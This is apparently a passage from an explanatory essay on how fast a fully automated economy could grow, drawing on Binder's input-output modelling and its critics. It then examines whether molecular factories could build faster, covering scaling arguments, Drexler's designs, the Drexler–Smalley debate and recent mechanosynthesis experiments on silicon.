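The fastest growth rates require the economy to reinvest everything it makes, but people would presumably want to consume some of the output. The last row of the table allows for this with a standard economic model, in which people weigh consumption now against greater consumption later. Binder's article gives a simpler example. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods and services to people.

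Growth need not stop when consumers have as much as they want, because most of the output in a fast-growing industry goes to other producers. Steelmakers sell to toolmakers, who sell to the builders of new steelworks, and this can continue for as long as the owners want a larger industry. There is also a great deal of unmet consumer demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

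However, ten times today's output is only a little over three doublings, which an economy at full speed might complete in about four years. Growth beyond that would need other motives. Binder expects competition to provide them, because a country or company that reinvests less soon falls behind. In one of his examples, two countries of the same size start with the same automated industry. One reinvests everything and the other half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. This is a plausible reason for governments to keep reinvesting, especially if they fear each other, but it is a prediction about politics, and the production data provide no evidence for or against it.

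### Getting there from the present economy

Even if AI could do every job tomorrow, output wouldn't double in the first year. The American economy produces a lot of healthcare, housing and consumer goods, and comparatively few machine tools. Before it could grow at the Von Neumann rate, it would have to change its mix of industries using the few machine tools it has.

Binder modelled this transition with 71 broader industries, requiring that people's consumption never fall below its present level. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because they start small and can draw resources from the rest of the economy. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. They would take 2.4 years to double in emergency operation, with no construction delays and almost all output above present consumption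 invested. With realistic construction delays, they would take about four years.

Later doublings are faster because the mix of industries has improved by then. If half of the country's income is invested and construction causes an average delay of six months, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. If 30 per cent is invested and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years. The number of robots grows from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

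Starting small would delay growth surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, investors use part of the country's income to set up a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they spend 13 per cent of national income on the sector every year, and in about twelve if they spend 0.1 per cent. Investing 130 times less makes the doubling take less than three times as long, because the sector's growth soon comes mostly from its own reinvested output.

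Binder expects investors in the early years to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. He thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. The model starts when full automation becomes possible and assumes that investors respond at once. In practice, they might hesitate or have begun building several years earlier.

### Designing for fast growth

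All the figures so far assume the production methods of 2017. Firms chose those methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, but in an automated industry labour would be cheap and borrowing expensive. The owners wouldn't need offices, changing rooms or driver's cabs. They would prefer cheap equipment that wore out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all that time.

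An automated industry might return to some older methods. A steelworks in 1947 employed many more people per tonne than a modern one but needed less machinery, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. By Binder's calculation, the Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but slowed the rate at which the economy could reproduce its own capital.

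Removing the buildings and services that exist only for human workers gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year in emergency operation. Better management, shorter-lived equipment and greater use of cheap robot labour raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41. Adding a choice of production methods from five different years since 1947 to better management and shorter-lived equipment gives 1.69 to 1.84. Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

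This estimate is much less secure than the one for present methods. It assumes that AI reduces construction times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated and that permits take no time. The older methods cover only 97 industries, those whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades. For shorter-lived equipment, the upper limits on how much designers could save came from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and are not based on measurements. The savings from doing without offices and similar facilities are the most believable part of the estimate, but they change the doubling time by only a few months.

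Energy also limits how fast the economy could grow, but the limit is high. Binder calculated the payback times of individual industries. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce as much of its product as is needed to replace that capital, including what its suppliers use. An economy cannot keep growing at a rate above one divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on. With the present mix of fuels, the longest payback times are about 40 days for oil and gas extraction and about 30 days for electricity generation. These would allow growth much faster than 1.15 a year, which is the limit for the economy as a whole because each industry also needs the products of all the others.

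If solar farms like today's supplied all the energy, the payback time for electricity would rise to 1.6 years. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of other industries would reduce it to 0.48, for a doubling time of 17 months. So an economy powered by these solar farms could not double in four to eight months, even with better-designed factories.

A different kind of solar farm might remove this limit. Binder sketches a panel made of thin plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and replace after a year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was needed to make it. After adding the energy to build the factories and a range of transport delays, he finds that the power supply could double in between ten days and a month. The design goes beyond today's technology because it uses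 perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. The estimate also covers only energy, and robots or chips might take longer to double.

### The assumption of full automation

The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a more theoretical analysis. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate even if research were not automated. They also find that automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Binder's calculations also support the view that growth can speed up without automated research, since the machines in them never improve. But both results require complete or very nearly complete automation.

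If a few tasks still needed people, the supply of workers would eventually limit growth, just as the supply of imported parts limits a factory without full closure. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to learn the remaining tasks in that time.

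The calculation is correct if workers can easily move between jobs, but many could not. An accountant would need years of training to repair high-voltage equipment. The remaining tasks would also probably be the hardest to automate, so four years might not be enough. The result depends heavily on the share of work left. If one task in five still needed people, the economy could grow only fivefold, or just over two doublings.

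Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider such tasks the main reason to expect slower growth. They call them weak links because they limit how much the whole chain of tasks can produce. In key sectors of the American economy, they find that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the other sources of productivity combined. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The tasks that people still do improve slowly and limit total output. The paper is a very preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers will change, but the argument applies to any forecast that assumes full automation.

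The kind of model that forecasters use is also disputed. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises projections based on the AK model, in which output equals capital, K, multiplied by a constant, A. Doubling the capital therefore always doubles the output, and growth never slows for lack of workers or anything else. Binder replaces the single constant with measurements from hundreds of industries, which is a great improvement, but he also assumes that twice the inputs will give twice the output. This is reasonable for a second steelworks next to the first, but less certain for an economy sixteen times as large, in which good sites and convenient water supplies might be scarce.

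*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and did not find them decisive. Binder thinks regulation is unlikely to stop an industrial explosion, because any country that allowed automated industry would become much richer than those that didn't. That may be true of a large country with its own mines and chip plants, but a smaller country would need to import equipment, and the countries that made it could refuse to sell.

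Many economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect. In the best-known forecast, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this forecast essentially keeps AI at its 2023 abilities for the whole decade. If so, the two results are compatible, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of automating a limited set of tasks and Binder calculated what would follow from automating all of them. Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines could make almost anything, and physical output could then double several times while GDP rose much less.

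Binder goes further and argues that a forecast of slow growth is in effect a forecast that full automation will not happen. This is too strong, because governments could restrict automated industry or its owners could choose to reinvest little. But he is right that the main disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and input-output tables contain no information about that. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to general AI, and that he has failed to automate his own job. As signs of progress in robotics, he mentions machines that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much easier tasks than running a copper mine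 or relining a blast furnace.

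## Why would very small machines build faster?

Binder's most optimistic estimate was that an automated industry using machines of ordinary size would double every four to eight months. In published designs, molecular factories would double in about an hour, which is thousands of times faster. Most of the difference comes from size, because a small machine moves shorter distances and needs to make less material to equal its own mass.

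### Size and speed

Suppose a robot arm one metre long can swing its tip through a metre in one second. An arm of the same shape but a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, would cover its own length in a millionth of a second. Moving a distance L at speed v takes time t = L/v, so at constant speed the time is proportional to the machine's length.

Simple mechanics suggests that the small arm could move at the same speed as the large one. The force a rod can bear is proportional to its cross-section, and so to L², while its mass is proportional to L³. The greatest acceleration it can survive is force divided by mass, and so is proportional to 1/L. Starting from rest with acceleration a, it covers its own length in a time √(2L/a). Since a is proportional to 1/L, this time is proportional to L, and the speed is the same at every size.

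If the one-metre arm has a mass of 100 kilograms and attaches a one-kilogram part every ten seconds, it handles its own mass in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the arm and the parts both shrink to a millionth of their length, the arm still has to attach a hundred parts to handle its own mass, but each takes ten microseconds, so the job takes a thousandth of a second. One such arm moves almost nothing, but 100 kilograms of them would handle a million times as much material per second as the single large arm.

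These arms join ready-made parts that shrink along with them. A machine that builds from molecules can't shrink its parts, because molecules come in fixed sizes. If it adds the same few atoms in each operation whatever its size, the number of operations it needs to build its own mass is proportional to L³. Each operation takes a time proportional to L, so the total time is proportional to L⁴. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) uses this fourth-power rule to compare the productivity of tools of different sizes.

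A solid cube a tenth of a micrometre wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) contains about 100 million atoms. A device with that many atoms, adding a million atoms a second, would add its own mass in 100 seconds. Under the rule above, a device ten times as wide would have a thousand times as many atoms and work ten times more slowly, so it would take twelve days. A device one millimetre wide would take about 30 billion years. A large machine can still move molecules in bulk, as chemical plants do, but it can't build much by placing them one at a time.

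### The ribosome

Ribosomes, which build proteins by joining amino acids into chains, show that a molecular machine can make its own weight of material within minutes. A ribosome in the gut bacterium *E. coli* contains 55 proteins, totaling about 7,400 amino acids. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* (Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini, 2024) gives its speed as 21 amino acids a second, so it could make a new set of its own proteins in about six minutes. BioNumbers' *Rule of thumb for fastest theoretical replication time* assumes 15 a second and gets eight minutes, but warns that the estimate could be off by a factor of two or three.

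A bacterial ribosome could make its own protein in six minutes, but protein is only about 37 per cent of its weight. The rest is RNA, which a different enzyme makes. To make its full weight in protein, a ribosome would have to join about 20,000 amino acids, which takes 16 minutes at 21 a second. If it never stopped, it would make about 33,000 times its own weight in a year. By comparison, the 1980 plan for a lunar installation relied on a chemical plant that could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year.

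A ribosome makes its own weight in protein quickly because it weighs so little, not because each step is fast. It adds amino acids at about the rate at which a fast sewing machine makes stitches.

Its speed also depends on the cell, which supplies finished amino acids, energy and instructions. *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (2023) calculates how long simplified cells would take to double. In that model, adding one pathway that makes amino acids from simpler building blocks raises the doubling time from 362 to 962 seconds. A whole bacterium takes longer because it must also make all its other parts. So greater closure slows reproduction here too, as it did for the lunar factory.

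### Drexler's route to molecular factories

Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981), published five years before *Engines of Creation*, proposed starting from the machinery of cells. Bulk methods leave more irregularities as devices shrink, whereas all molecules of a given kind have the same structure.

Drexler pointed to natural examples of the motors and bearings that molecular arms would need. Some chemical bonds let the groups they connect rotate, certain proteins can push or pull by changing shape, and bacteria swim with a rotary motor. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a solution until they happen to collide at the right angle with enough energy. An arm could control where they meet, and could press or strain them to help them react.

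Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from compact solids, with strong bonds running in all directions. These machines could work in a vacuum and use molecules too reactive to survive in water. He also expected production to be fully automatic, including making more production equipment, so that labour costs would approach zero.

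The paper argues mostly by analogy with cells and workshops, and contains no detailed design for a second-generation machine. The analogies are good evidence that molecules can serve as motors and bearings, but weaker evidence that protein machines could build hard machines, because cells don't contain a complete example of that step.

Drexler worked out designs for the harder machines in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The best-known is the assembler, which guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules. It resembles an industrial robot arm, and the replaceable molecular tool at its tip carries a few atoms. The arm presses the tool against the right spot on the product, a chemical reaction transfers the atoms, and the arm withdraws and takes a fresh tool. According to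 *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an arm would do this about a million times a second, and several thousand arms would fit in a cubic micrometre.

The factory in *Nanosystems* uses arms for only part of the work. It is a desktop machine with a mass of about one kilogram, and it builds a product in three phases:

1. A solution of small organic molecules enters the factory, where sorting devices select the right molecules and turn them to face the right way.
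2. Mills press the molecules together to make blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and one micrometre wide. A mill uses belts and rollers to repeat the same operation, so it needs less control than an arm.
3. Arms join these blocks into larger ones, and larger arms join those, until the product is complete.

Assembly has ten stages, and the machines get larger and slower from each stage to the next. Drexler calculated that the factory would make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres wide in roughly an hour.

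This method, called convergent assembly, needs few stages. If every object consists of a thousand smaller pieces, it is about ten times as wide as each piece, so ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car. The last stage largely determines how long the whole process takes. If an arm at that stage attaches a thousand pieces in a thousand seconds, the arms one stage earlier, which are a tenth of the size, do the same in 100 seconds, those before them in ten, and so on. If every stage has enough machines, all the earlier stages together add less than two minutes to the 17 minutes of the last.

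Popular accounts often describe something else, a "universal assembler" that picks up single atoms and can make any object. Drexler is partly responsible, since he wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", though he also wrote there that they could not build everything that could exist. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation*, and nowhere in *Nanosystems*.

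The later designs handle reactive molecules rather than loose atoms, and use a limited range of materials. In a 2015 conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Drexler said the feedstocks would be made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. He has called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. The chemist Richard Smalley strongly disagreed with him about whether the reactions would work as he proposed.

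### Why one device is not enough

A milligram of diamond contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. A device that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 million years to build it. Finishing the milligram in an hour would take 14 billion such devices, and finishing a kilogram in an hour would take 14 million billion.

If each device contained 100 million atoms, the 14 million billion devices would together weigh about 28 grams. A one-kilogram factory is therefore at least arithmetically plausible, since over 95 per cent of its mass would be left for the sorting devices, larger arms, pipes, computers and frame.

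The difficulty is making the devices. If a large laboratory instrument made them one at a time, the same problem would arise as with a single device making diamond. But if the devices can make more devices, their number can double repeatedly. Starting from one device, the number would pass 14 billion after 34 doublings and 14 million billion after 54. At one doubling an hour, 54 doublings would take a little over two days.

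Tiny devices can be made in large numbers without replicating. Chipmakers, for example, pattern billions of transistors side by side. A similar process could in principle make the first molecular tools in parallel, if it were precise enough, but their number would grow only as fast as the original plant could produce them.

### Factories that stay in place

Drexler's factory would reproduce only as a whole, like an ordinary automated industry. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes each device in it as doing a specialised job. One mill might make a bearing and another a section of an arm, but neither could make a mill.

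The devices would be fixed in place, like the machinery in a car plant, and would receive purified molecules, power, cooling and instructions from outside. No device would need to copy itself to make a product such as a computer. The factory would need to be able to make another factory only when its owners wanted more factories.

A free-living replicator would need much more equipment. It would have to find raw materials in its surroundings, separate them, obtain energy and carry or receive a full set of instructions, while staying small enough to copy itself quickly. None of this would help it make a better computer. According to a review by Open Philanthropy, Drexler regards his analysis of fixed factories as firmer than his earlier account of small mobile assemblers.

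Several more proposals describe fixed factories. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a single machine made up of many small programmable fabricators and estimates its mass, volume and power needs. Phoenix also criticises the earlier designs for giving too little detail to judge how difficult or useful they would be.

The one-hour figure assumes that a one-kilogram factory can make all of its own parts and that somebody supplies everything else. Twenty doublings would produce about 1,000 tonnes of factories. To double again in an hour, they would need at least another 1,000 tonnes of purified feedstock, and the power and cooling to process it. If ordinary chemical plants supplied the feedstock, they would soon limit growth, just as imported parts limit a factory without full closure.

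### Where simple scaling fails

The scaling argument, in which a small machine is a perfect model of a large one, works for distances and speeds. But heat makes every part of a machine vibrate, and the vibration matters more when the target is a single atom.

An arm behaves like a spring, so its tip wanders around the intended position. The typical error in one direction is

σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the stiffness, meaning the force needed to move the tip by a given distance. The formula comes from setting the average energy stored in the spring, ½k_sσ², equal to the average thermal energy available to it, ½k_B T. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives an error of about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the typical error is about an eighth of that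 distance.

Even small positioning errors matter because the device has to repeat the operation many millions of times. Suppose that an operation fails whenever the tip is more than half an atomic spacing from its target. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would then fail about once in 6,500 operations. If each operation placed one atom, a cube of 100 million atoms would contain some 15,000 mistakes. Making the arm three and a half times as stiff would lower the failure rate to about one in a trillion, the rate that Drexler gives for his designs. Only one cube in 10,000 would then contain a mistake. In real reactions, the chemistry also affects whether a misplaced molecule bonds, but the example shows how much a modest gain in stiffness could reduce errors.

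Stiffness limits how far it makes sense to shrink the arm. An arm's stiffness is proportional to its length if it keeps its shape, so an arm a tenth of the size has about three times the positioning error. The smaller arm still needs the same precision, because atoms stay the same size. Drexler therefore made his arms short, thick and much larger than the molecules they would handle. Cooling also helps modestly, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen the error would be about half as large as at room temperature.

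Inspection can remove many of the remaining mistakes. If one operation in 10,000 goes wrong and the inspecting device misses one mistake in 10,000, only one operation in 100 million leaves a mistake in the product. Drexler points out that some cells copy DNA with about one error per 100 billion units, partly because they check and correct the copy. Chemical bonds also limit errors in a way that Feynman's cascade of hands couldn't. A bond either forms or doesn't, so small inaccuracies in the arm's position need not add up from one operation to the next, as the looseness in a series of mechanical joints does.

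Surface forces are another complication. A part's surface area is proportional to the square of its length and its weight to the cube, so when its length shrinks a million times, surface forces become a million times stronger relative to its weight. A robot can drop a bolt into a box, but a molecular part may stick to the gripper. The designs therefore need tools that hold a part firmly and then release it, and surfaces free of stray molecules that could bond to them.

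Friction and wear also get worse. An ordinary bearing can lose many layers of atoms to sliding before it fails, but losing a single layer would ruin a bearing only a few atoms thick. Oil would not help, because its molecules would be about as large as the gear teeth. Drexler proposes smooth surfaces whose atoms stay firmly bonded as they slide past one another. If that works, the surfaces would hardly wear, but some drag would still generate heat.

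If speed stays constant and forces are proportional to area, the friction heat per cubic centimetre of machinery is inversely proportional to the machines' length. Machines a million times smaller would produce a million times as much heat in the same space. They must therefore either have much less friction or run more slowly than the simple scaling argument implies. An arm a tenth of a micrometre long that moves its own length and back a million times a second has an average speed of only 0.2 metres a second, about the speed of a slow hand movement. In a bearing whose drag is proportional to speed, halving the speed cuts the heat to a quarter but also halves the output.

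The reactions also release heat. If the factory wasted one electronvolt for every atom it placed, a little over a quarter of the energy of a typical carbon–carbon bond, making a kilogram of diamond would release about eight million joules. Over an hour, that is 2.2 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle, and would be easy to remove. Making the same kilogram in one second would release heat at eight megawatts. Under this assumption, the one-hour factory would be feasible to cool, but the need to remove heat would eventually limit how fast a factory could run.

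*Nanosystems* proposes removing heat by pumping coolant through a branching network of channels, like blood vessels. Drexler calculated that such a system could carry away 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre, about as much heat as forty kettles produce. That would be more than enough for the one-hour factory. But the coolant has to pass through the whole machine, and its channels and pumps take up space that could hold assembly devices.

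The scaling argument therefore gives a good reason to expect small machines to build much faster, but it can't establish a doubling time of an hour. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations and, according to Open Philanthropy, identified no specific technical flaws. But the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency such systems would eventually reach.

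## Does chemistry allow building with atomic precision, and what has been done?

Drexler's molecular factories depend on mechanosynthesis, making a chemical bond at a chosen place by mechanically positioning the molecules that react. Experiments now suggest that it works for a few simple reactions on silicon, in a vacuum and at very low temperatures. The largest carbon pattern reported so far contains 18 atoms, and nobody has used the method to build part of a machine.

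### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he gave two reasons why Drexler's assemblers could not work. To control a reaction, he argued, an assembler would have to steer every atom near the reaction site, which would take many tiny fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off in the right place.

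*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented four letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that they are unnecessary because the atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without fingers.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work only in water and so can't build anything unstable in water. Living things don't make crystals of silicon, steel or titanium. He also asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He said an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

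Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together and keep the others apart, preventing most unwanted reactions. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could do some of what a solvent or an enzyme normally does. If two molecules gave the wrong product, engineers would change the molecules or their positions, or choose a different product.

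Smalley made his best argument in the last letter. When two molecules react, many of their atoms shift, including atoms that don't form new bonds. The atoms have to move through a particular sequence of arrangements, but a robot arm can move in only a few directions. Smalley wrote that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

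Drexler had no list of tested reactions. He again proposed using molecular machines made in solution to build better ones, but could not point to a machine that anyone had made this way. Smalley didn't show that the list had to be short. An arm doesn't have to control every atom if the forces between the atoms lead them to the right product, as they do in ordinary chemistry. Smalley also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow.

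The Foresight Institute published another letter in which Drexler pointed out that Smalley himself had said in 1999 that people would learn to build things one atom at a time. By the end, the two men disagreed mainly about which reactions would work and how reliably, which they could not settle by letter.

### The 2006 review

The US committee that examined Drexler's calculations explained its reasoning in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Congress had asked it only about self-assembly, in which molecules jostle until they settle into a stable arrangement. The committee found that self-assembly could produce materials and simple devices but could not correct errors. The chance of a serious mistake therefore rises with the number of parts, until almost none of the products work.

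The committee then considered factories that would position molecules mechanically. It found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had never been demonstrated. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it, and the tools for building these structures did not exist. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within half a century, while nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparisons don't indicate whether such factories will be built.

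The committee also partly undermined Smalley's claim about water by noting that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment, and that engineers had begun to adapt biological molecules to conditions very different from those in a cell. It recommended funding research that could produce experiments and connect them to the long-term models.

### Moving single atoms

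In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out the company's name. The atoms stayed in place because the surface was extremely cold. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the experiment was evidence for precise positioning but not for precise chemistry.

Others worked with stronger bonds. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removed chosen hydrogen atoms with the current from an STM tip. The pattern is stable at room temperature. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a simple organic reaction on a copper surface. They used electrons from an STM tip to split iodine from two ring-shaped molecules, then pushed the rings together and joined them.

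In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved single atoms using mechanical force alone. They used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a fine tip and a surface. By pressing the tip gently on silicon, they removed one selected atom, and also put a single atom into an empty site. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues pressed a tip against a surface until an atom on the tip swapped places with one below it. By repeating this at room temperature, they wrote the letters "Si" in silicon atoms on a layer of tin.

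In all of these experiments, the researchers could not be sure which atoms were at the end of the tip, and the tip could change whenever it touched the surface. A reaction is hard to repeat reliably when the structure of one reactant is unknown.

### Turning the microscope around

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, dealt with this problem by reversing the usual arrangement. An ordinary STM scans a flat surface with a sharp tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes an inverted version, in which the moving probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres wide and tall molecules are scattered over the surface opposite. Each molecule serves as a sharp tip, and as the probe passes over it, the current produces an image of the atoms on the probe. The researchers build on the probe,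 using the molecules both to image it and to change it.

The main part of each molecule is a rigid cage of nine carbon atoms and one germanium atom. Three legs attach the cage to the surface, and two more carbon atoms capped with iodine sit on top. Chemists make the molecules by ordinary synthesis, so they all have the same structure. Some land on the surface in the wrong position, and the researchers have to avoid those. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and exposes a very reactive carbon atom.

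Barrera and colleagues first used this tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe. They switched off the voltage, lined the tool up with the chosen atom and moved the two surfaces together. They calculated that at a larger separation, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reach the tool. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin (about −269 °C), where the typical thermal energy is about 3,000 times smaller than that barrier, so heat could not have caused the reaction. Instead, the barrier shrinks and finally disappears as the surfaces approach each other, and the hydrogen then moves to the carbon atom, to which it bonds more strongly.

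The tool removed the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. This partly answers Smalley's last argument. On its final approach, the tool moved in a single direction, and the forces between the atoms completed the removal.

### Building with carbon

In May 2026 the company reported using the same tool to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, started with a silicon probe covered in hydrogen and cooled to 4 kelvin. The silicon atoms on its surface form rows with troughs between them. Each transfer of carbon then went as follows:

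1. The researchers used pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, which left two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They removed the iodine from a tool, at a distance from the building site.
3. They lined the tool up with the middle of the site, switched off the voltage, and brought the surfaces together and apart again. They took an image after each attempt and went 50 picometres closer on the next. (This is about a third of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.)
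4. When the image changed in a way that indicated a reaction, they moved to an unused tool and took a clearer image of the site.

In the proposed mechanism, the exposed carbon atom first bonds to one of the reactive silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the other carbon atom and the germanium breaks, leaving both carbon atoms on the probe. The free end then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, so the pair bridges the trough.

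The researchers repeated the procedure to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, making the 18-atom pattern. Pairs left in place at 4 kelvin were unchanged after days or weeks. The researchers also added a second pair to an existing one, forming a new carbon–carbon bond and a four-atom chain attached to the silicon at both ends.

The most complicated sequence made two of these chains side by side. It required four transfers, and the researchers tried each many times:

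| Transfer | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to a chain of four | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If these rates are independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The last rate is the least certain because it comes from only 32 attempts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent. This rate may be lower than the others because of crowding. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool sometimes bonds to the finished chain instead of the pair beside it, or that the new chain bonds to its neighbour.

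### Are the fingers sticky?

For a transfer to succeed, the carbon has to come off the tool. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking a carbon-germanium bond takes 5.20 electronvolts, while breaking a carbon-silicon bond takes 5.14. By these figures, the carbon should be slightly more likely to stay on the tool, yet in the experiments it nearly always came off. This doesn't contradict chemical theory, because the difference is very small and the calculation used simplified molecules. But it suggests that chemists will have to test many new reactions in the laboratory, because calculations may not be accurate enough to predict them.

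Site preparation also matters. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, with no layer of hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many of the others, the carbon stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface, much like the problem Smalley described. With this tool, the researchers could usually make only patterns that took about five operations or fewer.

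They then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two carbon atoms on top more firmly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). Blue and colleagues used it to remove about ten atoms in an L-shaped pattern.

*Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a cryonics website, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems, at least in these limited systems. Supporters of cryonics have an interest in this conclusion because they hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients. But the conclusion is fair if the experimental results are correct. The experiments involved no water or enzymes, and a change of tool made an unreliable reaction reliable.

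The results so far don't contradict Smalley's prediction that the list of workable reactions would be very short. The company has reported four basic operations: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching carbon to silicon and attaching carbon to carbon. It performed all four on silicon with closely related tools. The molecules are very small, so less can go wrong than with the larger ones a factory might need.

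### How reliable is the evidence?

An STM measures a current that depends on the arrangement of electrons, so researchers have to infer which elements are present. Cowie and colleagues give several reasons for believing they made pairs of carbon atoms. The tool's images changed in the same way every time, as they should if it had lost its carbon. The product looked like a computer simulation of a carbon pair, and it didn't match known defects in silicon.

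The company also made what appear to be the same pairs by another method. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, put acetylene on bare silicon and used electrons from an STM tip to remove its hydrogen. Acetylene has two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, so this should leave a carbon pair. They saw three new shapes that could change into one another but never back into acetylene, which suggests all three were the same molecule in different positions. Ethylene, which also has two carbon atoms, gave the same products.

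This is useful support, but MacLean and colleagues observed only six conversions in their main experiment on single acetylene molecules, and they too relied on STM images and simulations. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is weaker because nobody had reported it before, so there was no other sample to compare it with. The simulated image of the chain also contains a dark line that is missing from the real one, a difference Cowie and colleagues attribute to the microscope's limited resolution.

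All four papers come from CBN Nano Technologies. The Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the work on hydrogen removal and carbon placement. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have both promoted molecular manufacturing for decades, co-wrote three of the papers. Freitas also co-edited the NASA study of lunar factories.

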